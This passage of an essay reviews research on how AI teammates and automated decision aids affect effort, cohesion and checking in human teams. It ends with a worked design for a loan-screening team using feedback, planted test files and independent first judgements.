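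In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team* (2025), Qin, Lee and Sajda had teams of three steer a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings, with each member controlling a different part of its movement. Ten teams had three participants. Another 12 had two participants and "Alice", an experimenter with expert knowledge of the task whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Teams with Alice passed through fewer rings and spoke less often and for less time.

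Qin and colleagues suggest that the lack of communication contributed to the worse results, but it cannot be the main cause, because the gap was just as clear in trials where nobody was allowed to speak. People did not obviously slacken either. Participants who worked with Alice moved their controls more often than those in all-human teams, perhaps to make up for what they saw as weaknesses in the AI. The AI label may not explain all of these differences, because the two kinds of team took part in separate phases of the experiment, and Alice's operator had been trained to behave consistently, which may have made Alice seem stiff.

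Talking less to an AI partner than to a human one can be sensible. Ju and Aral point out that people who work together have to build rapport, support one another and repair conflicts, none of which is necessary with an AI. The danger is that people also stop having the conversations that connect them to their colleagues.

In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 knowledge workers to judge scenarios in which they did a task with or without AI. Participants said that after working with AI they would feel less connected to colleagues and be less likely to ask them for help, especially on brainstorming tasks. They were more willing to ask for help when the AI was in a shared workspace where colleagues could see how they used it. Managers' relationships seemed less vulnerable than those of other staff.

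These are intentions about imagined situations, and someone who asks fewer routine questions also interrupts colleagues less. But asking for help is one way people at work get to know and trust each other, and it shows colleagues that someone needs them. At Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that one person with AI could match a pair without it, so a colleague's help had already become less necessary. An AI may therefore make people feel dispensable to one another as well as to the task.

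Contact with an AI can also affect conversations that don't involve it. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had 97 people answer customer complaints with a version of ChatGPT that used either warm or formal language. When a person interviewed the participants afterwards, each remark they made contained an average of 3.00 words that their own chatbot had used, compared with 2.79 words from the other version. The difference of about one extra matching word in every five remarks is probably real but small, and using the same words as a machine doesn't necessarily bring colleagues closer together or push them apart.

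### Bonding against the machine

An AI that people dislike may bring them together. In their second experiment, Riedl and colleagues had 20 teams of three or four people solve a puzzle by video call. A recorded assistant interrupted at fixed intervals with helpful or useless hints, in a human or robotic voice. The researchers judged cohesion from pronouns, because groups that feel united tend to use words such as "we". By this measure, cohesion was strongest in teams with a useless robotic assistant and weak in teams with a useless assistant that sounded human. Riedl and colleagues think the robotic voice made the assistant easy to treat as an outsider, which gave the team something to unite against.

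Each version had only five teams, and the researchers pooled their pronoun counts, so one talkative team could account for much of the difference. No team worked without an assistant. Pronoun counts can also mislead. In the survival task, the GPT-4 agent used "we" and similar words more than twice as often as the students did, even though it was the socially detached member.

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found similar, tentative evidence over a longer period. It followed 17 student teams that worked with an AI teammate once a week for five weeks. In some teams the AI challenged hasty agreement, and in others it encouraged quiet members to speak. Students found the encouraging version less helpful throughout, and its critics called it a "yes-man" and an "annoying cheerleader". Yet teams with the encouraging version rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did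 at the start and higher at the end.

The encouragement may have worked slowly. But teams that found the AI less helpful tended to improve more (r = .64), so the students may have bonded by putting up with it together. Nixon and colleagues could not separate these explanations with only 17 teams. Because every team had an AI, they also could not tell whether collaboration would have improved as much without one. Still, the study suggests that an 18-minute experiment can miss how a group adapts.

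A team that becomes cohesive by uniting against a bad decision aid may check its results carefully, but may also ignore its correct warnings, which is called disuse.

### Has anyone tested cohesion as a remedy?

A direct test would raise cohesion among people who share an automated system and compare their effort with that of people who use the same system alone. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest experiments tried to create a bond between a person and a machine.

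In the oldest study, *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked 12 items by their importance for survival in a desert, discussed each item with a computer, and then ranked the list again. Half of them belonged to the "blue team" with a "blue computer", while the others were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Separately, half were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the others that only their own work would count.

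The team name had no detectable effect. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better, and moved their rankings closer to the computer's, although everyone received the same information. The computer's ranking also contained no expertise. The researchers derived it from each student's own list by a fixed rule, so an item that a student placed second, for example, always came fifth on the computer's list. Feeling like a team therefore made students follow the computer more, even though they had no better reason to.

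Researchers also use shared evaluation to produce loafing, so the students who felt most like teammates were in the condition where, according to loafing theory, effort should be lowest. Nass and colleagues did not measure how long or how carefully the students thought, so we can't tell whether those who adopted the computer's ranking did so out of team spirit or to save work.

In *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, Walliser (2017) argued that designers had concentrated on the machine's abilities and neglected how teammates interact. He concluded from two experiments that seeing the agent as part of a team, and developing the team, improved teamwork outcomes. But outcomes can improve without anyone trying harder. For example, team development often includes agreeing on goals and roles, which would help people coordinate. Savela and colleagues measured how strongly people identified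 with an imagined team that included robots, but they gave the team no work to do.

Researchers could run the missing test by combining two existing experiments. Pairs of strangers would first have either the kind of conversation that Karau and Hart used to create cohesion or the kind they used to prevent it. Each pair would then share the monitoring task from the Berlin experiment, a simulated chemical plant in which the computer logs every check. Other participants would do the task alone. If cohesion works as it does in all-human groups, the cohesive pairs should check about as much per person as people working alone, and the other pairs should check less.

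### When could cohesion offset a reliable machine?

Without such a test, theory is the best guide, and it suggests that cohesion will help less as the machine improves. In the Collective Effort Model, cohesion mainly raises how much people value the group's result, whereas a reliable machine weakens their belief that their own work will change it. The model multiplies the two, so if that belief falls to almost nothing, valuing the result more will barely increase effort.

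The welding example shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. The inspector's effort there is

s(1 − a)L/c,

where s is the inspector's share of the loss from a missed fault and a is the share of faults the machine catches. Cohesion can raise s, since people who care about their colleagues mind more when a mistake hurts the group. It cannot change a. Suppose that cohesion raises s from half to all of the loss, with L and c as before.

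| Faults the machine catches | Effort without cohesion | Effort with cohesion | Extra faults caught per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.90 | 4,500 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 180 |
| 95% | 0.023 | 0.045 | 11 |
| 99% | 0.0045 | 0.009 | Fewer than 1 |

Cohesion doubles the inspector's effort in every row, but an inspector working with a good machine makes very little effort to begin with. The number of extra faults found because of cohesion falls with the square of the machine's miss rate, because the inspector makes less effort and each bit of effort also finds fewer faults. An inspector working with a machine that catches 80% of faults would have to act as though each missed fault did five times its actual harm to try as hard as a fully committed inspector working without a machine. Loyalty that strong would be wasteful, since the burden of the extra searching would outweigh the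 harm it prevented.

Higher stakes change this conclusion. If each missed fault did 20 times as much harm, cohesion would raise effort from 0.45 to 0.90 even with a machine that catches 95% of faults. The inspector would find only 225 more faults per 10,000, but finding them would prevent as much harm as finding the 4,500 in the first row. A manager in a nuclear plant therefore has more reason to care about cohesion than a manager in a gift-bag factory with an equally good machine.

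Cohesion should also matter more where people have knowledge that the machine lacks. A machine that catches 95% of faults overall may catch hardly any of one unusual kind, and an inspector who knows this is still needed when that kind turns up. But cohesion does not give people this knowledge, and if everyone in a close team overestimates the machine, they may be slow to correct one another.

### Attachment to the machine

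The formula also shows why a bond among colleagues and a bond with the machine could have opposite effects on effort. Caring about colleagues raises s, while attachment to the machine may raise people's estimate of a if they trust it more than its record justifies. Suppose a team-building exercise did both. An inspector who used to bear half the loss now feels all of it, but also comes to believe that the machine catches 90% of faults when it catches 80%. The first change doubles effort and the second halves it, so effort stays at 0.09, even though the team would report more cohesion.

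Three studies together make it reasonable to worry that attachment to a machine causes people to miss its mistakes, though none of them shows that it does. In the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, people who saw the AI as a teammate also trusted it more (r = .60). In the 1996 study, students who felt like a team with a computer followed it more. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who thought their monitor was more reliable tended to make more errors.

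Attachment to a machine might also make people work harder. In Karau and Williams's experiment with close friends, people did more when they expected their friend to do well, whereas strangers loafed. Someone who felt the same way about a capable machine might try to keep up with it. The comparison is doubtful, because friends may hold back or push themselves partly to protect each other's feelings, which few people would do for a decision aid.

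Researchers who want to know whether cohesion helps therefore need to measure the two bonds separately. A single team cohesion score could rise because colleagues had become more committed to one another or because they had stopped questioning the machine.

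## How should a decision-support team be designed?

The right design depends on why people might stop checking. If nobody can tell who checked carefully, individual feedback can help. If a machine or a colleague makes someone's work unnecessary, feedback will not change that, and the person needs a different task. The evidence is strongest for individual feedback, mixed for bonuses and for asking people to judge before they see the machine's answer, and weakest for cohesion.

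### Making individual work visible

In the Berlin control room, pairs who expected individual feedback checked about as much per person as people working alone. What people are held accountable for also seems to matter. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for response speed or for tracking a target did not have the same effect. An employer who counts only how many cases people close should therefore not expect more careful checking.

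*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that making some professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported a similar pattern among students and pilots. This may be because careful people feel more accountable. An experimenter's request may add little for pilots because they already answer for their passengers' safety every working day.

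In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated the difference.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, though he seems to have missed the one with pilots. He then had 40 people play a simulation with an automated agent and no supervisor present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The comparison probably exaggerates what an employer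 could gain, because few employees believe that nobody records their work. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

According to Wilkins, a review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. Analysts who know that their manager admires the new software can protect themselves by agreeing with its recommendations. However, Hall (2015) lists studies that link accountability to tension at work and wasted resources, and notes that it can strengthen some biases as well as weaken others.

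Immediate feedback on mistakes may also help people reject faulty advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. Half received a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. That group rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, and the feedback also showed people when the assistant was unreliable. Most workplaces cannot tell staff immediately whether a decision was right.

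### Giving each person a separate job

When everyone on a team checks the same thing, each person becomes dispensable. The pairs in the Berlin experiment could have covered every diagnosis with fewer checks by taking turns. No study appears to have compared separate duties with duplicate checks in teams that share an automated aid, so the case for separate duties rests on this possible reduction in checks and on evidence about dispensability in all-human groups.

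A separate job also has to give the person something to do. In *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, Idaszak and Hulin (1989) had 112 male students work in pairs. Each student monitored half of a simulated process while a nature film played. The researchers taught some students the rules linking the components and asked them to correct problems before an alarm went off. They told the others that the computer would signal any problem, so they didn't need to watch the screen all the time.

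The active students noticed early warnings after an average of 6.7 seconds, compared with 8.8 for the passive students, and alarms after 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.8. They scored about half as much as the passive students on a quiz about the film. This shows that people pay more attention when their job is to prevent problems than when it is to wait for alarms. It does not show that the passive students loafed, because they were following their instructions. The active students found the work harder, and they remembered the state of the system only slightly better, a difference that could be due to chance.

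An aid can be designed to leave more or less of the decision to the team. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* compares signals that recommended a move in a game with ones that only told players to think carefully. Recommendations improved the immediate decision more, but the prompts to think also led to better play in the following moves. An aid for reviewing loan applications could similarly point out that an applicant's stated income does not match a payslip, without recommending a refusal.

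However, extra duties can backfire. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people become complacent about automation when other manual tasks compete for their attention. An analyst who also has to answer the phone may check the automation's output less, even if the employer has defined the job clearly.

### Asking for a human judgment first

If team members have to record their own answers before they see the machine's, they cannot wait for it to answer first. This should also reduce the influence of bad advice. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews changed people's opinions most when the summaries were negative and people saw them before the reviews. Summaries often had no effect on people who had already read the reviews.

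The same resistance can make people reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which one of 27 people had given a different answer from the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds that the person would adopt the AI's answer by about 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so better judgement among confident people is unlikely to explain the whole drop. But the analysis was exploratory, and the sample was small.

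*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, so no one is asked to change an answer they have already given. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

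These studies measured opinions and accuracy, not effort. Someone can still enter a careless guess before seeing the machine's answer, so recording first judgments works best if the employer also checks their quality.

### Paying for independent work

If people rely on a machine because they gain too little from thinking for themselves, an employer can pay them to do so. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or classify the picture themselves.

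One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 for solving a picture themselves when the AI had low confidence. The maximum payment was the same for everyone.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer at once | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
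| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the number of people who immediately accepted the AI's answer, but many then gave the same answer after clicking "solve". Some had probably reached it independently. Others said that, to get the bonus, they chose to solve pictures they would otherwise have left to the AI. An employer who counted only the clicks would greatly overestimate how much the bonus had increased independent thinking.

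The targeted bonus has an uncertain effect on accuracy. It raised accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations, but with 60 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. The published test makes the result look far more certain, apparently because the analysis in effect counted the weights as extra participants. The gain of 7.4 points on pictures where people tend to beat the AI is more promising, but chance alone would produce a gain that large about one time in six.

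The targeted bonus also increased mental load and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures finished gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 without a bonus, and 17.0 with a bonus on every picture. The extra care would be worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake mattered more than finishing another picture.

Setting the right bonus is also hard. According to the model in *When Thinking Pays Off*, it should equal the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. If someone would need $1 to make the effort of thinking worthwhile and would be right 90% of the time, the bonus should be about $1.11 for each correct answer. Employers rarely know either figure. A bonus that applies only when the AI's confidence is low also gives people no extra reason to look for mistakes it makes with high confidence. The planted errors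 that Yin and colleagues propose would address this if they appeared in cases where the AI's confidence seemed high.

### Group size, distance and discussion

In *Is Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Chidambaram and Tung (2005) varied the size and location of groups that used software to make decisions together. Members of smaller groups contributed more, and smaller groups had better results. People also contributed more when they were in the same place, but their groups' results were not significantly different. These findings give a stronger reason to keep teams small than to bring remote staff back to an office. The software only supported discussion between people, so the experiment does not show how large a team should be when a machine does part of the work.

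Groups with more ideas made worse decisions. Chidambaram and Tung relate this to the difficulty of combining different considerations.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found a similar gap between contributing and deciding well. They gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task, like the one Zercher and colleagues used, in which members had to pool their facts to choose the best city for a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some were reminded to share information, and others had a human or AI facilitator. The AI facilitator, built on GPT-4o, sent a message every 90 seconds and often asked quiet members by name to contribute.

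Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups without one. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 39% of the others. This may be partly because the AI reduced loafing by making silence noticeable, but some quiet members may have been shy rather than loafing.

The groups with the AI facilitator did not make better decisions, however. 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the groups with the facilitator had added up the advantages and disadvantages they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. A team whose facilitator tracks who has spoken may therefore also need a better way to weigh the facts, such as a written score for each option.

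Groups must also decide whether to talk before or after they see a machine's answer. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues had 46 students solve 19 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them. Some students worked alone with the AI, and others in groups of four. Everyone first answered privately. Some groups then agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's answer before talking.

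Groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, but more likely to reject the AI when it was right. Their final accuracy was 75%, compared with 79% for groups that saw the AI's answer first and 69% for individuals with the AI. The difference between the two kinds of group is weak evidence about which order is better, because there were only six groups according to the description, or seven according to the statistics, and those that talked first started with lower scores. They also had only one minute to consider the AI's answer, while the others had two minutes to discuss it. A team that talks first should set aside enough time to reconsider its answer after seeing the AI's.

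### When is cohesion worth building?

Cohesion is most useful when a good result depends on every member, or when people have to share knowledge and accept correction. Commitment to the task matters more than members liking each other, so a common goal, such as finding faults before they cause harm, is a better basis for cohesion than social events.

Contact between colleagues can help, but only if they have a reason to discuss the work. Idaszak and Hulin told some of their pairs to talk while diagnosing a system failure. Talking was associated with more plausible diagnoses among active students but less plausible ones among passive students. This contrast was not statistically significant (p = .08), but it fits how the students talked earlier, while monitoring the system. Active pairs made about 106 remarks about the task, compared with 50 in passive pairs, who spent much of their time on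 other subjects.

Students who talked during the diagnosis also felt it required less responsibility from them and reported less stress. Sharing responsibility was therefore pleasant for both kinds of pair but seemed to harm only the passive ones.

Cohesion should supplement individual feedback, not replace it. Close colleagues may trust each other to have checked, or feel reluctant to point out a friend's mistake. Without a record of who checked what, a manager could not tell whether a friendly team was also careful. Making people's contributions more visible need not damage relationships. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, between 77% and 80% of members said they would choose the same group again, with no clear difference between groups with and without a facilitator. However, this was a single question asked after a ten-minute discussion, so it cannot show how months of monitoring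 would affect relationships.

### Two analysts and a loan-screening aid

Suppose a lender has two analysts and an automated aid that recommends approving or refusing each of 1,000 loan applications a month. The recommendation appears at the top of the file, both analysts are supposed to read and sign every file, and their manager counts how many they finish. Each analyst can leave the reading to the other or to the aid, and their signatures don't show how carefully they read the file.

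The lender could make these changes:

| Change | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst reads each file, and the other reads it only if the first disagrees with the aid | Each analyst leaves the work to the other | Nobody rereads a file when the first analyst and the aid make the same mistake |
| The first analyst records a decision and a reason before seeing the aid's verdict | Waiting for the aid's answer | Someone has to read even the easy files |
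| The second analyst settles disagreements without knowing who decided what | The first analyst defends a mistake and ignores a good aid | Extra reading time |
| The manager adds files with planted errors and gives each analyst private feedback | Careless reading goes unnoticed | Time, stress and some loss of privacy |
| The analysts discuss a few settled cases each week | They stop learning from each other | Time, and a risk that they start making the same mistakes |

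Planted errors are better than old loans with known outcomes, because a sensible loan can still go unpaid and nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. They also provide feedback without recording analysts' every click or eye movement. The manager should tell the analysts that some files contain planted errors, but not which ones.

The feedback would be slow. It takes about 110 files with planted errors to distinguish an analyst who catches 80% of the errors from one who catches 70%. At 20 of these files a month for each analyst, that is more than five months. A manager who judged analysts after two weeks would mostly be rewarding or punishing them for luck.

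The lender should show analysts the aid's reasons automatically, but only after they have recorded their decisions, so that their first judgments stay independent. If analysts have to click a button to see the reasons, they may not click it. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which people acting as loan officers often chose not to learn why an AI had flagged a borrower as riskier.

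A rough calculation shows what the new reading procedure could achieve. If an analyst is right with probability p, the aid is right with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated, the final decision is right with probability

pq + p(p + q − 2pq).

The first part covers files that the first analyst and the aid both get right. The second part covers files on which they disagree and the second analyst is right. The table gives the number of correct decisions per 1,000 files.

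| | Aid right on 85% | Aid right on 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 850 | 950 |
| With analysts who are right on 80% | 912 | 944 |
| With careless analysts who are right on 70% | 847 | 889 |

With careful analysts and the weaker aid, the procedure takes 1,290 readings. If both analysts read every file and the team decided by majority among the three verdicts, the result would be equally accurate but take 2,000 readings. At ten minutes per reading, the procedure would save about 118 hours a month. The real gain in accuracy would probably be smaller than in the table, because some files are hard for both people and machines.

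The benefit would disappear if the analysts were careless. If they were right on only 70% of the files, the lender would do slightly better by accepting every verdict from the weaker aid. Choosing the order of judgment therefore does not remove the need for feedback.

### When to accept less human effort

Even careful analysts can make a very good aid worse. An analyst who is right on 80% of files has odds of four to one. The procedure beats the aid only if the aid's odds are worse than the square of that, 16 to one, which is equivalent to being right on about 94% of files. An aid that is right on 95% would do better alone, and making the analysts read every file would waste their time and introduce mistakes.

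If each reading costs $10, the procedure costs $12,900 for 1,000 files, or about $208 for each of the 62 mistakes it prevents with the weaker aid. The lender should accept less checking if an average mistake does less than $208 of harm, counting both its own losses and the harm to borrowers it wrongly refuses.

Ignoring a good aid leads to errors that are easy to overlook. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, students with the automated monitor responded correctly to an average of 83 of the 88 events that it announced accurately, compared with about 72 for students without it. This gain more than made up for the extra events they missed when the monitor failed. A manager who investigated only the cases where people trusted the machine too much would miss the larger number of cases where trusting it helped.

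A lender that accepts less effort on routine files can still keep its analysts. They could call employers to confirm applicants' income, hear appeals from people the aid has refused, and read the kinds of file on which the aid does badly. An aid that is right on 95% of all files may be right on only 60% of those from self-employed applicants, so analysts who are right on 80% of these would improve the decisions. The lender would still need to check a random sample of routine files, because the aid may become less accurate as the economy or the applicants change.
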